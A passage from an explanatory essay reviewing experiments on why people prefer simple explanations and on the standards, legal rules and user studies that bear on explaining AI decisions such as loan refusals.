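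In the first study, 291 participants judged antique clocks and similar cases on a scale from −5 (two causes) to 5 (one cause). Those who judged what had caused the observed problems gave an average answer of 1.84 when the causes were rare and 1.13 when they were common, so they leaned towards one cause even when two were four times as probable. Among the 96 of these people whose answers the researchers could classify, 43% favoured one cause in both conditions, and only 14% switched to two causes when the causes were common. The bias remained in a supplementary study that listed all eight combinations of present and absent causes, which made it hard to miss that some causes were marked as absent.

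In the second study, with 389 people, the researchers varied whether the absent causes mattered. In one version, Machine A in a factory needs both mineral and synthetic oil, Machine B needs mineral oil and Machine C needs synthetic oil. Someone has used both oils from the store. Refilling A would use both oils, whether or not anyone also refilled B and C. In the other version, A needs four ounces of oil, B and C need two each, and exactly four ounces have been used, so if A was refilled, B and C were not.

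This reduced the bias but did not remove it. The share of people who favoured one machine in both conditions fell from 63% to 52%, and the share who switched correctly rose from 16% to 34%. People also mentioned absent causes in 23% of their own written explanations, compared with 4%. On average, however, they still leaned towards one machine when refills were common.

The third study, with 302 people, described absences as causes with effects of their own. Some participants read about machines that were either on or off, and the rest read about machines in either high-power or low-power mode. In the second version, Machine A uses 100 watts in high-power mode and 10 in low, and Machines B and C each use 50 in high and 5 in low. A total of 110 watts could mean that only A is in high-power mode (100 + 5 + 5) or that only B and C are (10 + 50 + 50).

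| Version | Average when causes were rare | Average when causes were common |
|---|---|---|
| On or off | 2.52 | −0.90 |
| High power or low power | 2.19 | −1.89 |

With the two power modes, people favoured B and C in the common condition about as strongly as they favoured A in the rare one, which is the correct pattern. Replacing "off" with "low-power mode" removed the average bias, although 19% of people still favoured A in both conditions.

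However, the new wording also removed the difference in simplicity, because all three machines now do something in both explanations and neither cites fewer causes. People who liked one cause for any other reason, such as its being easier to think about, would have had no reason to prefer either explanation. The second study is better evidence on this point because one explanation still cited fewer causes, but its effect was smaller.

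Ignoring absent causes is often sensible. Someone who explains that Alice fetched a glass of water because she was thirsty could not list every reason that did not apply, such as watering a plant or putting out a fire. When causes are rare, leaving out the absent ones seldom changes which explanation is more likely. One participant in the second study explicitly used this shortcut, writing that the complex explanation was less likely because it involved "two separate events as opposed to one single event".

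### Explanations for later use

People usually want to use an explanation for more than understanding the event itself. A mechanic who knows why one coffee machine failed, for example, can check others for the same fault. Lombrozo has argued that people favour explanations with the kind of information they will need to make predictions and act later, even if they have no particular use in mind.

She and a colleague tested this in 2006 with explanations that cite a purpose. People accept that hearts exist to pump blood, but most reject the idea that rain exists to make plants grow. In five experiments, people accepted such explanations only if the purpose had helped to bring the thing about, and some people also required this to have happened through a general process that follows a predictable pattern. An explanation that cites a one-off accident can be true, but it is little help in understanding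 later cases.

The same idea could explain why people prefer stable causes. The participants who read about the zelmos already knew how the plants affected animals with each kind of water, so they were not uncertain about the facts. But a relation that holds with both kinds of water is more useful to someone who will meet other zelmos and does not know which kind they drink.

Having few causes could make an explanation useful in other ways. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that simple explanations are easier to remember, teach and apply without mistakes. An explanation can have these benefits without being the most probable one, or even strictly true. Galileo's law of falling bodies is only approximately true, but it is easier to use than Newton's and accurate enough for a stone dropped from a roof. Usefulness still depends partly on truth, because a badly wrong explanation will eventually produce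 bad predictions.

When Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave participants the priors and likelihoods, simplicity still affected how satisfying they found an explanation. This is the best evidence that people value simplicity for something other than probability. It doesn't show that they value simpler explanations for being more useful later, because the participants never had to remember, teach or apply what they had read. They might just have enjoyed the simpler explanation more.

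### A liking for efficient means

Sehl, Friedman and Denison proposed the fourth answer, that a liking for simple explanations is part of a general liking for efficient methods. Their paper, *Doing things efficiently* (2024), reports seven experiments. Rost describes some of the tasks in *Brain Lessons*, a commentary for trial lawyers.

In the first experiment, invented creatures called Gozo flies turn purple if they eat both of the minerals alion and balion, or if they eat a third mineral, calion. Some participants had to explain why a fly was purple, and others had to choose the most appealing way to turn one purple. With no other information, people in both groups tended to choose calion. The researchers suggest that people who explain an outcome also have a goal, which is to account for it, and that they can do so with fewer causes by citing calion.

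Later experiments added statistics. In one, ancon turns rocks purple 90% of the time, bancon turns them rough 90% of the time, and cancon does both 65% of the time. Rost reports that when the complex method was more reliable in this way, people became more likely to choose it, both as a method and as an explanation.

For someone making a purple, rough rock, that is the right choice. If the two effects are independent, ancon and bancon together succeed 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time, compared with 65% for cancon. Explaining a rock that is already purple and rough is different, because it also matters how often rocks meet each molecule. Suppose each molecule reaches 10% of rocks independently:

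cancon: 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065

ancon and bancon: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.0081

Cancon is then eight times as probable as the pair, although it is the less reliable method. The pair would be more probable only if each molecule reached more than about 80% of rocks. People who judge explanations as they judge methods will therefore sometimes give up the simple explanation too soon.

In the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl says that people found more common causes more appealing both as explanations and as methods. A cause's base rate is relevant to an explanation, but it should not affect the choice of a method when both minerals are already available. Its effect on that choice is some evidence that people use one process to judge both explanations and methods, though they may also have assumed that common minerals are cheaper or easier to find.

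### How far the answers fit together

Most of these answers can be true at once. Ignoring absent causes is a way of estimating probability that works well when causes are rare. A person could use simplicity to guess at probabilities and also gain efficiency and later use from simple explanations. *Re-Evaluating* proposes that people respond to how easy an explanation is to process, which conflicts more sharply with all the accounts in which they respond to the number of causes.

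Each answer is also hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. If people use simplicity only to estimate probability, it should stop affecting satisfaction once they know the priors and likelihoods, but it still had an effect. Clearer wording and the label "simplest" also shouldn't matter when the base rates stay the same.

Ignoring absent causes cannot explain Lombrozo's original result. In the group where 50 aliens had the single disease and about 100 had the pair, students should have favoured the pair by 2 to 1 if they ignored absences and by more than 4 to 1 if they counted them, but two-thirds chose the single disease. Pacer and Lombrozo's diamond structure creates a similar problem, since people who overlooked the denial of Hummel's disease should have found the proximal explanation more probable, but most chose the complete one. In the first clock study, people also leaned towards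 one cause more strongly when explaining a fault than when judging which faults a randomly chosen clock would have (1.84 compared with 0.82 when causes were rare), even though the absences were the same in both questions.

In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, the preference for a single disease nearly disappeared when participants learned how many aliens had both diseases, even though they were still asked which explanation was most satisfying. That information should have made little difference if people chose single causes mainly because they are easier to remember and pass on. However, her participants had to choose one explanation, and might have given the single disease some credit on a rating scale, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants did. The memory distortions that follow a simple but improbable choice are also a poor basis for later predictions.

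The efficiency account has the most difficulty explaining why readers wanted several causes for China's population growth. Its supporters can reply that those readers had a more demanding goal, which one cause would not have met. That may be right, but supporters then need an independent way to tell what a person's goal is. Otherwise the account could explain a preference for any number of causes.

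These disagreements about psychology don't affect Sober's position on whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true. When a doctor knows the relevant base rates and how reliably each disease produces the symptoms, counting the diseases provides no further evidence about which diagnosis is true. When the doctor has to guess these, the count is useful to the extent that the diseases are rare and occur independently.

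## Competing standards for explanations of AI decisions

Researchers disagree about what standard a short explanation of an AI decision should meet. A doctor deciding between one disease and two is trying to find out what is wrong with a patient. When an AI system refuses a loan, the lender already has the system that made the decision and can run it again with different inputs. But the full calculation may involve thousands of numbers, so the lender has to choose what to tell the applicant.

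Suppose a lender's system scores applications from 0 to 100 and approves those that reach 60. The average applicant scores 65, and one applicant scores 48. A feature attribution divides the 17-point difference among the inputs. Her debts lowered her score by 9 points, two missed payments by 6, a short time in her job by 3 and a short credit history by 2, while her income raised it by 2 and her savings by 1. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as "You would have got the loan if your debt payments had been 20% of your income instead of 45%."

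### Explanations that suit people

One view is that an explanation of an AI decision should have the features people look for in explanations from each other. This view owes much to the computer scientist Tim Miller, whose review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* appeared online in 2017 and in a journal in 2019. Miller complained that people who built explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. To find a better basis, he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences.

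He concluded that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they pick one or two causes and rarely expect a complete list. They also find causes more satisfying than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most students got the same mark. By these standards, the lender should tell the applicant why it refused her instead of approving her, citing her debts and perhaps her missed payments.

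Miller also treated explanation as a kind of conversation, in which a considerate speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. One experiment he describes suggests that extra information can do harm. Participants predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also read irrelevant facts about him, their predictions became less extreme. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, so participants had probably assumed that anything they were told was relevant.

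According to Miller, how far these preferences should count against the truth depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to report the most likely causes, simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs can help to choose among them. If the aim is to build trust, he says that designers should consider these criteria "beside or even above likelihood", because people may trust a system more when they understand and accept its explanations.

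Miller regards truth as necessary for a good explanation and does not advise lenders to invent reasons. But the advice about trust is risky for a lender who can check what the system did. A lender who chooses a less likely explanation because applicants accept it more readily is telling them something that is probably false, and they may then trust a system they shouldn't.

The case for citing only one or two causes is also weaker than it looked in 2017. The applicant's debts and missed payments both lowered her score, whereas the diagnoses of Lombrozo's alien were competing explanations. She may want to hear about both, just as readers wanted to hear about multiple causes of China's population growth.

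### How brevity became a measurement

Researchers were counting the parts of explanations long before Miller's review. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI without asking people, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) trace such measures back to at least 1995. They cite Miller's review in giving a psychological reason for explanations to be short, a property they call parsimony, which is that people struggle with too much information.

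They found 362 publications that proposed measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The group that measures an explanation's size draws on 51 publications, and only two groups draw on more. For a feature attribution, the simplest version counts the inputs whose share of the result is not zero:

size(e) = ‖e‖₀ = number of inputs j for which e_j ≠ 0

e is the list of shares, and e_j is the share given to input j. The applicant's attribution has a size of 6. Since most systems give nearly every input some small share, researchers often count only shares above a cut-off. A cut-off of 2.5 points reduces the size to 3, and one of 5 points reduces it to 2. A lender could improve its score just by raising the cut-off. Other measures avoid this by calculating how concentrated the shares are, so an explanation scores well if a few inputs account for most of the total.

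Designers of counterfactual explanations usually call the same property sparsity, and count the inputs that would have to change:

sparsity(x, x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₀

One standard compares an applicant's real details with altered versions that would have succeeded, and prefers the version that changes the fewest inputs. Cutting her debt payments from 45% of her income to 20% changes one input. Cutting them to 35%, staying in her job for another year and saving a little more would change three, but she might find those changes much easier. Counting inputs ignores the size of each change and how hard it would be for her to make.

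Many methods build sparsity into the search for an explanation. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining an automated decision by finding the closest set of inputs that would have produced a different result, using a distance measure that tends to favour changing few inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this makes some evaluations circular. If a method is designed to minimise the number of changes, a low number is poor evidence that the explanation is good. They also accept that counting changes is only a substitute for finding out whether people understand.

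### Explanations with scientific virtues

Other researchers want explanations of AI to meet the standards of good scientific theories. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) was written for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. It describes a case in which two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performed the same task. Both explanations seemed valid, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

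Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word "virtue" only for features that make an explanation more likely to be true, not for those that researchers happen to value. A user's satisfaction therefore does not count in an explanation's favor by itself. An explanation's virtues matter only if it refers to real parts of the model, traces a chain of causes through them and makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

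Their measure of accuracy is what Bayes' rule calls the likelihood:

Acc(E) = P(x | E)

E is now the explanation, and x is the set of observations that it was meant to fit.

For unification, they adapt Wojtowicz and DeDeo's co-explanation score. Instead of calculating it only for the facts actually observed, they average it over everything that could be observed if the explanation were true:

Unif(E) = average of log { P(x | E) / [P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …] }

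Suppose the lender's system judges one person's applications for a car loan and a home loan. One explanation is that a single internal component decides both, so the results always match, with approval and refusal equally likely. The chance that the system refuses both is 0.5, while multiplying the separate chances of refusal gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The ratio is 2, and it is also 2 if the system approves both. Taking the base-2 logarithm gives this explanation a unification score of 1. An explanation with two unrelated components that each refuse half the time has a score of 0.

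An explanation that predicted both results with certainty would have a unification score of 0, because every probability in the formula would be 1. An explanation scores higher for connecting results that it leaves uncertain, so the score doesn't measure how many decisions it covers. An applicant who asks for a "general" explanation probably wants a rule that applies to other people too, and she could get one even if its score were low.

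#### Three kinds of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define simplicity in three ways, and prefer lower values on each:

- Parsimony, Pars(E), is the number of entities the explanation says exist.
- Conciseness, DL(E) = |E|_B, is the length of the explanation in bits, for a reader who already has the background theory B.
- Complexity, k(E), is usually the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation.

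These measures can disagree because a complicated entity and a plain one count equally toward parsimony, and because a long text may follow a short rule. The table compares three invented explanations of how a lending system treats debt and other inputs. The lengths include only the numbers in each explanation, at 10 bits per number.

| Explanation | Entities | Length as written | Shortest program |
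|---|---|---|---|
| One "risk index", made from 50 inputs with unrelated weights | 1 | 500 bits | about 500 bits |
| Thirty separate inputs with unrelated weights | 30 | 300 bits | about 300 bits |
| A list of the highest debt allowed at each of 100 evenly spaced incomes, always 40% of income | 2 | 1,000 bits | about 200 bits |

The risk index ranks first on parsimony, the 30 inputs on conciseness and the list of debts on complexity. Even the parsimony ranking is debatable, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that it is often unclear what counts as one entity. Counting the 50 inputs instead of the index would move that explanation from first place to last.

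Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to describe a network's internal activity as a combination of features from a large dictionary. They used to judge a description's simplicity by how few features were active at once. But naming two features from a dictionary of 1,000 takes about 20 bits, and so does naming one from a dictionary of a million. A bigger dictionary can therefore make a description look simpler without making it shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length in bits instead discouraged needless splitting of features and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

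They also combine accuracy and complexity in one score, log Acc(E) − k(E), and call an explanation "hard to vary" if every small edit would lower the score. With base-2 logarithms, an addition that makes the explanation one bit longer must at least double the probability of the observations to be worthwhile. So an explanation can cite many causes and still score well if each one improves the fit enough.

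This standard gives researchers a reason to reject a pleasing but inaccurate explanation. Its weakness is the claim that simplicity is a sign of truth. Sober would ask what makes this true in a particular case, and the answer is not obvious for a network trained on hundreds of inputs. The training may have favoured a simple rule, or it may have produced a tangle of small influences that no short explanation can capture.

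*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an organisation keep a permanent record for each AI system, including a set of readable rules that reproduces every decision observed so far. If a new decision contradicts the rules, someone has to revise them. Compactness is only a practical reason to choose between sets of rules that already fit every observed decision. The rules are not meant to describe the system's hidden reasoning, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to refer to real parts inside the system. A set of rules could therefore match every past decision and still be wrong about why the system made it.

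### Faithful explanations that people can use

A refused applicant needs to know what produced her result and whether she can change or challenge it. She may not need a good theory of the whole system. People who start from these needs put faithfulness to how the system made the decision first, regardless of which explanations people prefer.

Dembinsky and colleagues take this side when they rank their criteria. They treat faithfulness, which they call "fidelity", as the foundation, because anything could serve as an explanation if it did not have to be correct. Next, they require that repeating the process give the same explanation and that small changes in the inputs change it only slightly. Parsimony and agreement with human expectations come after these. They offer the ranking only as a general guide, and add that parsimony is often the most practical concern when the aim is to make explanations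 accessible.

A loan decision illustrates their reason for distrusting human expectations. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she lost 5 points because of the length of her surname. Either the explanation is wrong or the system really uses her surname, and she cannot tell which from the explanation alone. If the lender replaces the explanation with a more plausible one, she may never learn about a serious fault in the system.

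Fidelity, as they define it, also includes completeness. "Your debts were too high" is correct but leaves out the missed payments, so it is less faithful than an explanation that gives both. Completeness therefore conflicts directly with sparsity. A lender can test faithfulness by changing the inputs an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the score moves as much as the explanation implies. This test can mislead when inputs overlap. If the system uses both a person's salary and the tax she pays, hiding one may hardly affect the score.

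Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for avoiding this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can read directly. If the model were a short table of points, for instance, the lender could show the applicant the calculation itself. Dembinsky and colleagues think this may be preferable when such a model performs about as well.

A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful, and people may need different information to act on a decision than to contest it. To get a loan next year, the applicant needs to know about factors she can change, such as her debts. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know about the recorded missed payments, which she can't undo but may be able to show never happened. If her postcode had also lowered her score, a counterfactual explanation about debt would be true and practical, but it wouldn't alert her that the lender might be treating her neighbourhood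 unfairly.

### What the law requires

US law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that disclosing more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

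That guidance favours brevity, but the lender may not choose reasons because they are appealing. According to the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. In the invented case, four inputs lowered the score, so a notice could list all of them. The counterfactual explanation about debt would probably not be enough by itself, because it omits the missed payments.

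The commentary also shows that "principal" has more than one reasonable meaning. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants or with the average among those who only just passed, and the two methods can produce different lists of reasons. If people who only just pass also tend to have short credit histories, a short history will look important only in the first comparison. The lender also doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may give her little idea of what to change.

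European law requires more explanation of the process. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

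The court tied this right to the customer's ability to contest the decision, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but telling her "how far" requires more than one example of a change that would have altered the result. The explanation must also describe the process "actually applied", so a concise account that misdescribes it is not enough. If a company says that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides what the customer may see.

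The EU's AI Act adds a separate right in Article 86. *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* says that a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The data protection rule concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 can also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision based on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

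It is less clear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but did not amend Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that the delay is limited to Chapter III, and Article 86 is outside that chapter. However, the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions, so a lender could argue that its system is not yet high-risk and that the right therefore does not apply until December 2027.

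Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A person refused a loan today by a private lender's existing system may therefore have a stronger claim under the data protection rules than under the Act, if the decision was fully automated.

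## How users respond to short, long and general AI explanations

Miller's advice to give users one or two causes, and the sparsity measures that reward doing so, rest on assumptions about how people respond to explanations. Researchers have tested these assumptions by measuring whether people like an explanation, usually on a rating scale, and whether it helps them predict what the system will do or make better decisions with it. A refused loan applicant may like the lender's reasons and still not know whether the system would have approved a smaller loan.

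### Whether people prefer shorter rules

Machine learning researchers have often assumed that rules with fewer conditions are easier to interpret. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tested whether people also find shorter rules more plausible. Participants compared pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data. In one pair, the short rule said that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, while the long rule gave four conditions, including a broad gill and brown spores. The rules in each pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate, but participants did not know this.

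In the first experiment, which collected 1,002 judgements, people rated longer rules as more plausible in two of the four subjects and shorter rules as more plausible in none. The correlation between a rule's extra length and its plausibility was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms, 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, and close to 0 for rules about road accidents and films.

Some participants may have misread the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so a reader could think that an extra condition makes a rule apply to more cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with people who had first passed a test on this point. The correlation disappeared for cities (−0.03) but fell only to 0.28 for mushrooms. However, 44% of people failed the new mushroom quiz, compared with 13% for the old one, so those who remained may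 have been more careful readers in general. The mushroom result also comes from only ten pairs of rules.

In a third experiment, on films, people were told how many cases each rule covered and how often it was right. In one pair, a rule covered 995 films and was right about 52% of them, while a longer rule covered 55 films and was right about 53%. People's preferences correlated with the percentages (0.24) but not detectably with the number of films covered (−0.08), even though a percentage based on 995 films is much more reliable than one based on 55.

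In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied explanations from a system that reasons step by step, for example from reports about a ship to the conclusion that it is fishing illegally. They produced shorter versions by removing up to three kinds of information: routine logical steps, the rules that connect the evidence to the conclusion, and background knowledge. They recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111, who rated two versions side by side on seven-point scales.

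People generally preferred the version with more causes. Average satisfaction was 6.24 when the researchers removed only the routine steps, and 4.95 when they removed all three kinds of information. People rated the full version, which included the routine steps, as more complete than the one without them (5.89 compared with 5.35) but not as more satisfying (5.14 compared with 5.57, a difference that was not significant). One full explanation, about a blizzard, stated each part of the weather forecast and then repeated the parts in longer and longer lists. Five experts with a defence background also preferred more detail and complained about repetition.

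These participants could see exactly what the shorter version lacked because they could compare it with the longer one. They may also have valued the connecting rules more than the number of causes. One participant complained that a short explanation of fog was "disjointed", because it listed weather conditions without saying how they lead to fog. People were less impressed by true statements they considered obvious, such as that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25.

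Specialists may find very short explanations even less useful. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a computer's diagnostic rules for being too short. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people used an AI system to mark arousals in sleep recordings. Six preferred a medium level of detail, two a detailed explanation and nobody a brief one, though eight people are too few to establish a general preference.

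### Feasible advice and the right amount of detail

Counterfactual explanations usually also serve as advice, which gives people another reason to be satisfied or dissatisfied with them. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 such explanations by 196 people, after excluding ten others for careless answers. In one explanation, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education was told that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

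Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6, along with seven other qualities. The researchers then fitted a straight-line model, which comes out roughly as:

satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + three smaller terms

Feasibility means that the suggested changes are realistic, and trust means that they would bring about the desired result. When all other ratings were equal, a feasibility rating one point higher predicted a satisfaction rating 0.36 points higher. The model accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, it still accounted for 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor.

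The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the role of feasibility and trust. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ratings, measured satisfaction by people's agreement with the statement "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". Someone who thinks the suggested change is impossible, or would not work, would find it hard to agree with that. The results are therefore better evidence of what people want from advice than of what they want from explanations in general.

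The 2025 paper also concludes that complexity appears to be independent of satisfaction, so adding detail need not make people less satisfied. The data do not support this conclusion as stated, because they show a clear but nonlinear relationship. Participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 meaning the level was right. High satisfaction clustered around 0, and low satisfaction was more common at both ends.

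Suppose that average satisfaction was 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2 at the five points of the complexity scale, and that equal numbers of people chose each point. The best-fitting straight line would be flat, at 3.4. Anyone who looked only at its slope would conclude that complexity made no difference, although satisfaction more than doubles between either end and the middle. A model with a squared term can detect the peak:

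satisfaction = a + b × complexity + c × complexity²

If c is negative, satisfaction rises to a maximum and then falls.

The slope in the real data was small but positive, perhaps because the explanations were more often too simple than too complex. Their average complexity rating was −0.26, and on the simple side of the scale a higher rating is closer to the ideal.

Domnich and colleagues also tried a random forest, which can capture satisfaction that peaks at a middle level of complexity, and it predicted satisfaction no better than the linear model. Complexity may therefore add little to the prediction once the other ratings are known. But people may rate an explanation lower for trust or completeness because it is too simple, in which case complexity affects satisfaction through those ratings.

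The result is also hard to use for designing explanations, because the scale measures whether people thought the amount of detail was right, not how much detail there was. Someone who answers 0 may have seen one suggested change or five. To find out whether people are happier with fewer changes, researchers would have to vary the number of changes while keeping the total effort about the same.

### Whether people can use longer explanations

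People may dislike a long explanation and still use it correctly. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan et al., 2018) reports six experiments that varied the length of explanations, the number of new concepts in them and how often they repeated the same terms. Added complexity generally made people slower and less satisfied but had much less effect on their accuracy. The researchers suggest that people compensated for the harder task by taking more time. A loan applicant at home can do this too, but a doctor in an emergency may not have time.

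The kind of complexity also matters. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), reports that introducing new concepts slowed people down much more than repeating terms did. Explanations of equal length can therefore take very different amounts of effort to understand.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some people could see how the model calculated its answer. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

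### When people can predict a complicated system

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that companies often don't have to choose between a system that people can follow and one that performs well. Companies would face that choice if people could only predict systems with few parts. But they think what matters is how hard the system's behaviour is for a person to grasp, which can be very different from how much computing it needs.

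Researchers tested 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts on 1,250 people. Each participant saw political posts that one algorithm had placed at the top or bottom of a feed, with no information about how it worked. Participants practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then made predictions about new pairs without feedback, where random guessing would have been right half the time.

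The researchers expected people to predict correctly only if an algorithm met three conditions. It had to use a concept that people readily think of in that setting, the concept had to be a single idea, and the algorithm had to apply it much as people would. People's predictions were right 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time otherwise, which is barely better than guessing. The table lists some of the algorithms.

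| What the algorithm ranked posts by | How it worked | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | A count | At least 79.6% |
| Severe toxicity | A deep-learning model | At least 79.6% |
| Writing quality | Ratings from a large language model | At least 79.6% |
| Commas, as a share of punctuation | A count | At most 61.6% |
| First-person pronouns | A count | At most 61.6% |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | A short formula | At most 61.6% |
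| How caring a post is | A language model of middling accuracy | At most 61.6% |

A language model that rates writing quality performs an enormous number of calculations, but most people have a single idea of good writing that roughly matches its ratings. The formula that combines likes, retweets and views needs only a little arithmetic, but its result doesn't match any idea people already have. Counting commas takes little calculation and is a familiar idea, but hardly anyone looking at political posts thinks of commas. People have an idea of what caring means, but the model's ratings of it often differed from theirs.

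This is a problem for measures that count the parts of an explanation. In the previous section, the invented "risk index" made from 50 unrelated inputs counted as one entity, but nobody could use it to guess what the lender would decide. "Engagement", by contrast, covers likes, views and replies, and many people treat it as one idea. What counts as one idea also depends on the audience. A doctor may think of a group of symptoms as one disorder, while a patient thinks of them as separate symptoms.

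Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked, and their theories show the familiar preference for few causes. A little over half named a single feature, as did almost half of those whose theories were wrong. People whose theories were completely wrong made correct predictions 55% of the time, and the number of features in the theory made little difference to their accuracy. Many chose the most visible features. When likes, views and replies had no effect on the ranking, 44% of participants still thought they did.

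People can make correct predictions without knowing the real cause. In the experiment, ranking the posts by views gave the same order as ranking them by likes, so participants who thought that the algorithm counted views could do perfectly well. One woman got 87% of her predictions right by putting shorter posts first, although her algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Her theory would fail if short posts stopped scoring well on that formula.

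Popowski and colleagues tested whether people could work out an algorithm without being given an explanation of it. The researchers themselves judged which algorithms met the three conditions, and some of those that failed were artificial, such as one that favoured posts with odd digits in their numbers of likes and views. Their results suggest that people could easily predict an algorithm that counts commas once they were told what it does, because the only obstacle was that nobody thought of commas. Telling people that an algorithm looks for caring posts would help less, because their judgments of which posts are caring would still differ from its classifications.

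### Ranges, single points and general rules

"This feed puts the best-written posts first" is a general explanation because it applies to every post. Participants whose theory completely matched their algorithm made correct predictions 97.5% of the time. A counterfactual explanation is usually much narrower, for example that the AI would value a house €50,000 lower if it had 100 square metres of living space instead of 120. Some newer methods give a range, such as 95 to 105 square metres, which covers many possible houses.

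In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two by having 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with an AI system's help. Each person received either no explanation or one that gave ranges, single points, or scores for the importance of each input.

The experiment had three parts. In the first, people saw the AI's estimate, along with an explanation if there was one, before estimating the true price themselves. In the second, they saw only the details of the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's estimate. In the third, they chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves.

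People who received ranges gave more accurate estimates in the first part of the study than people with no explanation, and they chose the AI more often in the third. Neither of the other groups differed significantly from those without an explanation. The researchers' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior goes further than their results, because they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced the average error by 0.164 on the study's standardised scale and single points reduced it by 0.123. The difference between these reductions is only a third of the reduction from single points.

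It is also doubtful that ranges improved people's understanding of the AI. In the second part, which tested this most directly, the groups did not differ in how well they predicted the AI's estimates, even though people had the chance to learn from seeing the AI's actual estimate and the explanation after each of 20 answers. The better estimates in the first part may have come from staying closer to the AI's figure, which was on the screen. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so staying closer to the AI would have helped even those who had learned nothing about how it worked.

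In the third part, the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. People in every group then chose the AI most of the time, and ranges no longer made a difference. The researchers kept the AI's accuracy the same throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether people who received ranges would have known when to stop relying on it.

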